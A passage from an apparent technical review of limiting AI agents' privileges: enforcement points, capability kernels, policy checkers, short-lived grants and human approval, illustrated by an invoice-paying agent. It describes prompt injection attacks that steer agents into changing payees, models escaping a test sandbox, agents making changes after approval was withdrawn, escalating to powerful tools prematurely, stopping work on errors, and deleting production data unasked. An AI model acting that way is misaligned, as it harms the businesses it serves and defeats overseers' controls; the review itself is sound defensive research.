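| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and privilege labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

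The privilege labels halved premature escalation, but mostly by delaying it. In one scenario, the model with labels tried all three ordinary tools, received three temporary errors and then chose the same powerful tool it had chosen without labels. The instruction did more to prevent escalation, probably because it tells the model to retry at the same privilege level. With both the labels and the instruction, seven of the eight models finished a larger share of tasks using only ordinary tools.

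Labels are easy to add, but a model can also follow false ones. In a smaller test on two models, most of the effect remained after 30% of the labeled costs were replaced with random numbers. An attacker who can edit a tool's description could presumably make a dangerous tool look harmless, so the labels have to come from a source that the attacker can't change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely escalated, but with no extra help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safe, and may be what the company wants for a payment, but someone then has to finish the work.

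Even a much better model would not be a sufficient control. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If an attacker sends 200 different messages and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces how many bad requests a model makes, but they exclude the model from authorisation decisions, partly because its compliance leaves no record of which policy allowed the action.

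### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues identify six places where a system can check a tool call and block it.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A guard next to the model | The tool's name and inputs | Calls that take another route, and often the current state of the data |
| A guard in the host program | The task, the earlier steps and any sub-agents | Anything outside that host's own framework |
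| A wrapper around one tool | The inputs to that tool | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| A gateway in front of the services | The operation, the record and the details in the token | Often the task, and whether an outsider's text led to the call |
| A sandbox run by the operating system | Files, network connections and processes | What the action means to the business |
| The service itself | The operation and the record | Often everything about the caller except whose credential it is |

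A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than a check close to the resource. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay the packaging firm €4,200. A guard in the host can verify that the agent is working on the firm's invoice and that the order database has confirmed a match. But if the agent can also run commands, it might reach the payment system without passing the guard. A check in the payment system applies to every payment, whatever route the request took, but it has no information about which invoice the payment is for.

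The €10,000 ceiling therefore belongs in the payment system, which needs no context to apply it. The matching rule is harder to place because the payment system, although the stronger enforcement point, lacks the order data needed to check it. One solution is to require an order number with every payment and have the payment system look up the match in the order database, rather than rely on the agent for that data.

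Surapani and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already let customers of their cloud platforms restrict which categories of tool or service an agent may use. These controls can determine whether an agent may call the payment system, but not whether a particular payment is part of its assigned task.

It is hard to choose where to enforce limits on agents whose actions have no obvious meaning. A browser agent moves a pointer and presses keys, and a rule about clicks at certain coordinates would break whenever the page changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce. A request to post a comment on issue 745, for example, looks the same however the agent found the button.

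Surapani and colleagues also discuss AgentBound, which applies written policies at the point where the Model Context Protocol runs a tool. The small server programs that provide these tools often have broad access to the computer they run on. AgentBound does not require changes to these servers.

The software that checks each call must also withstand attack. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was the environment's only way out. The models were subject to a limit, but the software that enforced it failed. Alhindi therefore moves enforcement into seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, the kernel's code does what its specification requires. The proofs don't yet cover the configuration Alhindi's prototype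 uses.

### Checking which tools the agent may use

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a chat channel. The testers plant an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. The benchmark records whether the agent finished its task and whether the attack succeeded.

In Alhindi's design, each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. An agent can use a tool only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable reference that grants the right to use the tool. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks three times each, using GPT-4o mini. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent had capabilities for every function, and 7% of the time when it had only those its task needed. The model still received the full list of functions, but the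 kernel refused all 2,095 attempts to call a function for which the agent had no capability.

The restriction may also have blocked some legitimate work. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 68% when it had every function. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of only 37 tasks could easily miss a real drop. Alhindi did not measure delay, because the prototype ran on emulated hardware.

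Two features of the test make the 7% figure look better than it should. The permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, so they fitted each task better than a list that someone writes in advance. Some attacks also failed only because GPT-4o mini didn't carry them out. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that makes every call an attack needs, 27% of attacks got through.

Much simpler filters can achieve similar results. AgentDojo includes one that asks a model which tools the task needs before work starts, then removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated this filter's results on 76 tasks with GPT-4o and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded and that the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack. The models and tasks differ from Alhindi's, so the figures aren't directly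 comparable, but they suggest that most of the reduction in successful attacks comes from removing tools, regardless of which software removes them. The kernel's advantage is that the agent can't bypass it.

### Checking the inputs to each call

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), goes further by checking inputs as well as tool names. Its rules allow or forbid a tool when the inputs meet stated conditions. A rule for the invoice agent might allow a payment only if the amount is at most €4,200 and the account number is the one on file for the packaging firm. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

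A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, and this is where an attacker might interfere. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the solver checks whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

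$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If a change only narrows the agent's permissions, the agent can do nothing new, and Progent applies the change automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Suppose the invoice agent starts with permission to pay any registered supplier up to €10,000. Limiting it to paying the packaging firm up to €4,200 needs no approval. Adding an account number from an email to the accounts it can pay needs approval, however convincing the email is.

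With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and Progent cut this to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well the model writes policies, without any added protection from the approval step. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

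*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result could lead the system to loosen those policies. The solver addresses the second objection only if whoever approves policy expansions rejects the bad ones. Even with automatic approval, when Shi and colleagues tried attacks that told the policy-writing model to permit more tools, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

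Sources disagree on whether Progent reduces agents' ability to complete ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear loss, based on figures from the Progent paper itself. That comparison dates from January 2026, and Shi and colleagues revised Progent in May, which may explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues give no figure for any delay Progent adds.

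### Checking again at every step

AgenTRIM, a system by Betser and colleagues, changes which tools an agent can use at each step. It first runs the agent in a safe environment to find out which tools the agent really has and what they do. It then labels each tool as low-risk if it only reads, or high-risk if it changes something. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools for those calls. If it proposes a mixture, AgenTRIM allows the low-risk tools and delays the high-risk calls until a later step.

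A second language model then judges each high-risk call. It sees only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning, so a misled agent can't persuade it to approve the call. But AgenTRIM writes the summary partly from what the tools returned, so text from a malicious email could still reach the second model. That model also has the same kind of error rate that makes an agent's self-restraint unreliable.

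On AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than the benchmark's four built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. However, tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. Betser and colleagues also compared CaMeL and AgentArmor, which took roughly three to nine times as long as an undefended agent.

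Doubling the processing time hardly matters for the invoice agent, because it works overnight, but it might make a customer-service agent too slow to use. The delay could lead a company to check only the high-risk calls, which is reasonable as long as no tool labelled low-risk can read the whole supplier register.

The people who built these systems also reported all of these results, and an attack success rate covers only the attacks that the testers tried. An attacker who finds a new approach is limited by what the agent can still do. Two other projects measure privilege more directly. Parkinson and colleagues say that GrantBox measures how agents misuse their privileges under attack, and that Ajar measures the privilege that a defence leaves open. Ajar's measure is closer to the second yardstick, the worst harm the agent could still do, because it does not depend on whether a particular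 attack worked.

### A valid credential used for the wrong party

Many attacks that get past these checks are examples of the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy named in 1988. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and also does work for others. It becomes confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break in, because the program acts with its own credential.

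Surapani and colleagues describe how this could happen with invoices. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent then calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

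The manufacturer's invoice agent would be an even easier target because paying is part of its job. If a fraudster's invoice gets the agent to overwrite the packaging firm's account number, the agent uses a valid permission on behalf of the fraudster instead of the manufacturer.

Alhindi tested an attack of this kind on a team of five agents that handles a small firm's payments. The malicious email came from a supplier's usual address, as if someone had taken over the mailbox, and contained a genuine invoice that matched an order. It also said the supplier had a new bank account and included a note telling any AI assistant to update the account before approving the invoice. The agent that read email could not change anything itself, but it could pass text to other agents.

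In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator, the agent allowed to edit the list of payees. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The kernel allowed the changes because each step was within the agents' permissions. No money went to the attacker during the test because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account numbers, but the next payments would have gone to the new ones.

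Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. The note reached no agent in 40 further runs, and no account changed. The program works because it keeps the attacker's sentences from being read by any model. But it would also discard a genuine notice of new bank details, so the manufacturer would need another way to receive those, such as a form sent to a member of staff.

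Capabilities are meant to prevent confused deputies more generally. Surapani and colleagues explain that if a program can act only through specific references it has received, an outsider's text can't make it use unrelated authority. This works only if the references are narrow. About half of the attacks that succeeded against Alhindi's restricted agent used the function for sending money, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. The capability didn't limit who could receive the money. A capability to pay one invoice to one account would have stopped those attacks, although someone would have to issue a new one for each invoice.

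### What a perfect check still permits

Suppose the enforcement point never fails and the agent can't bypass it. Every call that takes effect is then in $A(P)$, the set that the policy allows. If $R$ is the set of calls that would be right in the circumstances, the remaining risk is

$$A(P) \setminus R,$$

the calls that are allowed but wrong. Better enforcement can't make this set smaller. Only a better policy can, and some of the facts that make a payment right or wrong are not available to any policy.

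A stricter policy can reduce how much money an agent could lose. With permission to pay any account up to €10,000, the invoice agent could lose €2 million before the five-day reconciliation. Suppose the payment system also requires each payment to match an unpaid open order and sends the money only to the account in the supplier register. The company has €900,000 in open orders, including €60,000 with its largest supplier. If no new orders arrive that week, a fraudster who gets one supplier's account number changed can divert at most €60,000, and would have to change every supplier's record to divert the full €900,000.

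The agent has the same six permissions in both cases, and the whole reduction comes from rules about inputs. Those rules add very little delay, because looking up an order takes far less time than calling a language model.

Some harmful payments would still satisfy every rule. The agent could pay for goods that never arrived, if the order database doesn't record deliveries. It could also pay a supplier weeks early, which would cost the company some interest but no principal. Surapani and colleagues add that a sequence of steps can be harmful even when each step is acceptable, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email.

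An attack can also steer an agent towards a bad choice among permitted options. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and they removed two of them from AgentDojo before testing. In both, planted text persuades a travel agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. A policy that allows the agent to book hotels can't easily specify which hotel is best, because the user delegated that judgement to the agent. Progent's 1.0% result therefore applies to attacks that need a forbidden call or input, and is little evidence about attacks that only influence a choice.

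Tracking where information came from can close part of the gap. In CaMeL, a trusted model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and an interpreter records the origin of every value the agent uses. A policy can then refuse a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email. Alhindi suggests such a check could have stopped the remaining attacks that used the money-sending function. Betser and colleagues report that CaMeL's low attack rate came with very low task success, although a narrow job like paying invoices might suffer less than the varied tasks in AgentDojo.

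Such a rule works for the invoice agent's payments but not for its changes to bank details, because genuine new account numbers also arrive by email. Those changes still depend on staff phoning the supplier. The enforcement point can check that a member of staff recorded the call, but not that the person who answered worked for the supplier.

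## Granting access only when it is needed

Even with limits on each call, the invoice agent's account always holds all six permissions, including on nights and public holidays. With just-in-time access, it would permanently hold only a few of them, such as permission to read the mailbox.

### From request to record

Suppose the packaging firm has changed banks, and someone in accounts has phoned the firm to confirm the new account number. The agent now needs to edit the firm's record.

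1. The host sends a request to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The request names the permission, the supplier and the ticket in which staff recorded the phone call.
2. The server applies a policy. Here, the ticket must exist, concern the same supplier and still be open.
3. The server issues a signed token that states the permission, the supplier, the service that may accept it and the time it expires.
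4. The host presents the token with the tool call. The supplier register checks the token and changes the account number.
5. After 15 minutes, the register rejects the token.
6. If staff learn sooner that the bank notice was forged, they revoke the grant early.
7. The systems involved log the whole sequence. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role and scope in force, the resource, the action, the time, any user the agent acted for, and an identifier that links the request to the change it caused.

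The agent must prove its identity before it can request anything, so it still needs one lasting credential. Surapani and colleagues call this its bootstrap identity and keep it separate from the authority to act. Someone who steals the bootstrap credential can't edit a record directly, but can request a grant. The policy in step 2 should therefore depend on something the thief can't supply, such as a ticket that only staff can create.

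Revoking a token early is easy to get wrong. If the register checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires at 15 minutes. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes, just as they test any other feature.

### Evidence from human administrators

Companies developed just-in-time access for staff with powerful accounts. Google (2024) describes Access on Demand, which it uses for the engineers who maintain its services. An engineer who is eligible for a role doesn't hold its permissions until they give a business reason and a second authorised person approves. The grant typically lasts less than a day.

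This scheme is part of a wider approach called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every change to a live system to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited emergency procedure. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, estimated that the approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in its scope. Google staff had classified a sample of the company's written outage reports and extrapolated to the rest.

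That figure is weak evidence for time limits. It measures the effect of the whole approach, and automation or software checks may account for most of the benefit. It also counts outages, not thefts or fraud. And it depends on Google's own judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

Apparently no one has published an estimate of how much harm just-in-time access for AI agents prevents in real use. The available evidence consists of arithmetic and laboratory tests of particular mechanisms.

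### Hours of access and calls per grant

Suppose the manufacturer's agent releases payments in four batches a day, each under a 15-minute grant, on 250 working days a year. A standing permission would be live for $24 \times 365 = 8{,}760$ hours a year. The grants are live for

$$4 \times 0.25 \times 250 = 250 \text{ hours},$$

which is about 97% less.

This reduction helps if someone steals a credential and tries it at an arbitrary time. For example, a payment token copied from an old log file will almost certainly have expired. The reduction also helps with forgotten agents, because their extra permissions expire without anyone removing them.

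The 97% doesn't apply to an attack that arrives through the agent's work. A fraudster's email takes effect when the agent reads it, and the agent may have an access grant at that moment or be able to request one. At one call a second, the agent can make 900 calls in 15 minutes. If the payment system's only limit is €10,000 per payment, those calls could pay out €9 million. A human administrator might manage a few dozen actions in that time, so the same time limit restricts an agent far less than a person.

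Shortening the grant is a poor remedy. If the agent makes one call a second, limiting it to ten payments would require a ten-second grant, and any delay in the payment system would interrupt legitimate work.

### Caps on count, amount and reversibility

A cap on the number of payments limits a fast agent directly. Let $a$ be the maximum payment, $r$ the agent's calls per second, $D$ the length of a grant in seconds, and $n$ the number of payments each grant allows. If the agent receives $k$ grants before anyone checks the accounts, and the payment system also enforces a total of $B$ over that period, the most it can pay out is

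$$L = \min\bigl(k \times a \times \min(rD,\, n),\; B\bigr).$$

Staff reconcile the bank account every five working days, so $k = 20$.

| Limits in force, with at most €10,000 per payment | Most the agent could pay out in five working days |
|---|---|
| 15-minute grants | €180 million, or whatever the account holds |
| 15-minute grants of ten payments each | €2 million |
| The same, with a total of €500,000 over any five working days | €500,000 |

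The €2 million is the same as the loss calculated earlier for a standing permission with a limit of 40 payments a day. Four grants of ten payments also allow 40 a day, so the time limit adds no protection against a misled agent. If the cap resets with each grant, the possible loss depends on how many grants the agent can get. The €500,000 cap therefore has to apply across grants, and the payment system has to keep the running total.

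Capping the agent's total payments delays some legitimate work. If genuine invoices come to about €400,000 in a normal week, the agent would rarely reach the €500,000 limit, but in a busy week some suppliers would have to wait until a person raised it.

Limits on the number of calls matter for reading data as well, because an agent that can look up only one supplier at a time can still copy all 3,000 records in 50 minutes at one lookup a second. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend rate limits to stop anyone from extracting or altering user data in bulk. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Spending is easy to limit because amounts can be added, but it is much less clear how to total the sensitivity of 50 documents.

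The remaining limit depends on whether staff can undo an action. Iyer and Babu rate a tool as low-risk if it only reads, medium-risk if its changes are reversible or affect little, and high-risk if they are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. A company can sometimes lower an action's risk rating by delaying its effect. For example, if the agent may only schedule payments for ten o'clock the next morning, a clerk can cancel them until then. This reduces losses only if the clerk checks the queue and can recognise a bad payment, and suppliers are paid a day later.

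### Grants for a task or a single call

A grant can also be tied to the work itself, so that it covers less than a whole type of operation.

| The grant is bound to | Example for the invoice agent | When it ends | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A period | Release payments for 15 minutes | At the time limit | Release any payment the general rules allow |
| A task | Pay the packaging firm what its order states, into its registered account | When the task is complete | Carry out the task on the basis of a false record |
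| A single call | Release €4,200 to one account number, once | After one use, or within seconds | Make that payment, even if the invoice is false |

*Beyond OAuth* describes PAuth, a system that ties authority to a task. The user signs a task written in ordinary language, and each service independently determines which call it should receive. In the main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it exceeds $1,000, to pay a quarter of the balance from a Chase account.

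Both banks receive the signed text. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary software then extracts the one call Chase should receive and the calculation behind it. *Beyond OAuth* calls this specification a slice. Here the slice is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance, made only if that balance is over $1,000.

The agent then requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, that states the value and where it came from. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with a request to pay $300. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides 1,200 by four and accepts the payment. If the agent requests $301, or sends $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent can't alter the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

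An agent with a $500 spending cap could pay $499 when its user wants to pay $100. PAuth would allow only the $100, and nothing further once the task is complete. PAuth doesn't prevent the agent from replaying an authorised call in another session, so the service must still do that.

The developers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, such as payments, bookings and online purchases. They also tested 634 calls that deviated from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. When every task was fully specified, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and blocked all the deviating calls. With the original wording, only 71 tasks ran without a question to the user, because the others left out details or referred to instructions in a file. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model and the type of task.

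These results show that exact matching works when the task text is precise, but not how often users write such text. The developers rewrote the vague tasks themselves. Stopping a call in these tests also meant asking the user about it, so the protection still depends on the user's answer.

PAuth would suit the invoice agent's payments better than its changes to bank details. For a payment, the amount can come from the order database and the account number from the supplier register, each in a signed envelope. A new account number in the text of an email has no signed source, so PAuth would refer it to a person. Nobody writes a task for each invoice that arrives overnight, so the manufacturer would also need a separate program to create one after each match.

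Other designs limit each grant to one call. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) presents a broker that ties each credential to a signed description of the intended action and makes it valid for one transaction. The paper contrasts this with conventional systems for administrators, which check a person's identity or approval ticket and then open a session for a set time. Single-call grants limit a misled agent the most, but they require a separate decision for every call.

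### What the token standards support

Most of these ideas have some support in OAuth and its extensions.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access token | Limits how long a leaked token works | Anything the agent does before expiry |
| Audience restriction | Makes a token valid at one service only | Misuse at that service |
| Key-bound token (DPoP) | Requires proof that the sender holds a private key | Misuse by the agent, which holds the key |
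| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details such as an amount and a recipient | Values that only become known during the task |
| Token exchange | Lets a service obtain a token to act for a user at another service | Whether the user's task calls for the action |

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an implementation of key-bound tokens in eight predefined cases, including a stolen token without its key, a replayed proof and an attempt to exceed the permitted action. All eight gave the intended result. Binding a token to a key therefore helps prevent a thief from using it, even before it expires, unless the thief also gets the key.

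The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, revised in July, makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover tools that an agent reaches over the web, while tools that run on the same computer should take credentials from their environment. When an agent contacts a protected web service without a token, the service refuses the request and can list the required scopes. The agent's software then sends the user to an authorisation server, obtains a token and tries again.

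The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says servers should issue short-lived tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. The protocol also supports refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent with a 15-minute access token and a refresh token that works for months has standing access in practice. Reviewers should therefore check how long the refresh token lasts.

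An agent that needs another scope during its work can get it through a procedure in the protocol called step-up authorisation. The service rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the agent's software requests a new token with that scope and all the earlier ones. Permissions therefore accumulate, because no step in the procedure removes a scope. For example, an agent that begins by reading files and later needs to write one ends up with a token that allows both.

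WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, an account by the software company's engineers, describes the problem this rule solved. A service named only the scope each operation required, so a client that replaced its old scopes with the new one kept losing permissions it needed, and the two programs looped endlessly. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents scope retention and the refresh-token guidance as support for long-running agents. Microsoft, however, recommends that an agent return automatically to its minimal role when a workflow ends. A company can do both by discarding the token after each task and starting the next with the smallest set of scopes.

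### Approvals that go out of date

A grant can become wrong before it expires. Suppose staff approve a new account number for the packaging firm at 9:00, and the agent reads the approval. At 9:04 the firm phones to say that it never changed banks, and staff withdraw the approval. At 9:05 the agent edits the record. A check that the record has not changed since 9:00 would pass, because only the approval has changed.

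*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how agents behave in such cases. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received a notice of the change, a tool for checking the current status, or neither. The figures below give the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

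| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents couldn't have detected every change, but they also missed many that their ordinary reading tools would have revealed. A status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

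Even a model that always acts on notices can act too late, because someone may withdraw an approval after the agent's last check. Santos-Grueiro therefore places the decisive check in the service, when it applies the change. If a different system holds the approval, that system issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change. The whole exchange typically took about 50 milliseconds. In tests with coding agents built on GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a service without this check published code in all 12 runs after the approval to publish had been withdrawn, while the service with the check published none.

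The check must also test every condition against the same approval. Suppose a clerk approves a payment against an order, and the buyer then amends the order. A second clerk approves the payment against the amended order but later withdraws that approval. If the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current order, the first clerk's approval passes one check and the second clerk's passes the other, although no live approval covers the amended order. Santos-Grueiro requires one approval to meet every condition. This error has so far appeared only in constructed cases.

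Simpler forms of stale approval have occurred in released products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products, 13 of them for OpenClaw. In five of the 17, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and OpenClaw ran the new version under the old approval.

### Access that expires too soon

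Short grants limit stale authority, but they can end before the agent finishes. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 workers changing separate records through one program. The median delay between obtaining a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no changes succeeded when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, while about 99% succeeded at one second and all of them at ten. In a later cloud test, giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes succeeded within the 100-millisecond limit. Reducing software delays can therefore be an alternative to longer grants.

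The same problem occurs in jobs that take hours. Suppose the invoice agent needs three hours to clear the invoices at the end of the month. It needs twelve 15-minute grants, and if a person takes ten minutes to approve each one, the job takes five hours. If it runs overnight with nobody there to approve the next grant, it stops when the current one expires. The agent may by then have marked an invoice as matched without paying it, so somebody has to sort out the unfinished work in the morning.

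After a few such mornings, someone is likely to grant access for the whole night, or permanently. Microsoft describes teams doing something similar when they give an agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot project moving and never narrow it. Time limits that are too short can therefore leave an agent with more access than moderate ones would have.

It is better to renew a grant automatically while the same task is running, without resetting its caps. The overnight agent could then receive 12 consecutive grants under one limit on the total it pays. If it reaches that limit, it stops and waits for a person. Emergencies need a separate procedure, usually called break-glass access, which bypasses the normal checks and alerts others. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on practice at Google, that such access can become routine unless coworkers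 review each use.

### Who decides on the request

Software can apply a fixed rule to grant or refuse access when the relevant facts are already in a computer system. Google lets engineers run safe commands, such as listing how much capacity a service uses, without approval, but requires a second person for risky ones, such as deleting data. For the invoice agent, the software can check that an order is open and that the payment is no more than the amount remaining on it.

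Rules work best when the request refers to a record. Barrett and colleagues recommend attaching a ticket or case number to sensitive actions so that software can check, for example, that an employee viewed the data of the customer who opened the case. A written explanation is harder to check automatically. An agent's explanation is also poor evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any request.

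A model is more useful for translating a loosely worded task into a narrow grant than for judging whether an agent should get one. PAuth uses a model for this translation and shows it only the user's task and the list of tools, so a malicious email can't influence it. PAuth allows only calls that match the translation, so a wrong translation usually leads to an unnecessary question to the user.

Some decisions require a person because no system holds the necessary fact, such as whether the supplier really changed banks. Under OAuth, the user usually gives consent when first connecting the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that the agent may then act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user did not foresee. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a live database using a permission granted three hours earlier. The Model Context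 Protocol has no standard way for the service to require a person to confirm again before such an action.

Companies can also let administrators, instead of individual users, decide which agents may reach which services. Descope, another identity vendor, describes an official extension to the protocol in which administrators set this policy and users see no consent screens. This prevents an employee from connecting an agent to the payroll, but the administrators' policy becomes the only decision made before the token is issued.

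Narrower grants require more approval decisions. With four payment batches a day, the head of accounts payable could consider every request. With one grant per payment, there would be about 40 requests a day, and *Beyond OAuth* predicts that people faced with such a stream will switch on automatic approval.

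## Asking a person to approve each action

Most of the evidence on how people handle repeated approval requests comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Their approval prompts show the user the proposed command or edit before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can also write rules in a settings file. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule always produces a prompt.

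### Anthropic's test with a planted command

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the data behind the decision. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A test with a planted error is more useful evidence, because approval rates alone prove little.

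A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

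| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. A person asked to approve each command is therefore a weak backup for the classifier.

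Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so the later group may have included more people who click quickly. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

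Anthropic sells the product that did better in this test. The testers were probably less careful because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own code, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, which is the other kind of error a reviewer can make. These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but an engineer guarding a live database might do much better than 13.6%.

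The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent caused harm that scored at least 7, such as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

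Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead.

### How users remove the prompts

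Many users had already turned off prompts themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A rule allowing Python is hardly narrower than one allowing every command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data out. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

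62% of users had either tried bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users hadn't switched off. Each allow rule is a standing privilege that lasts until somebody deletes it.

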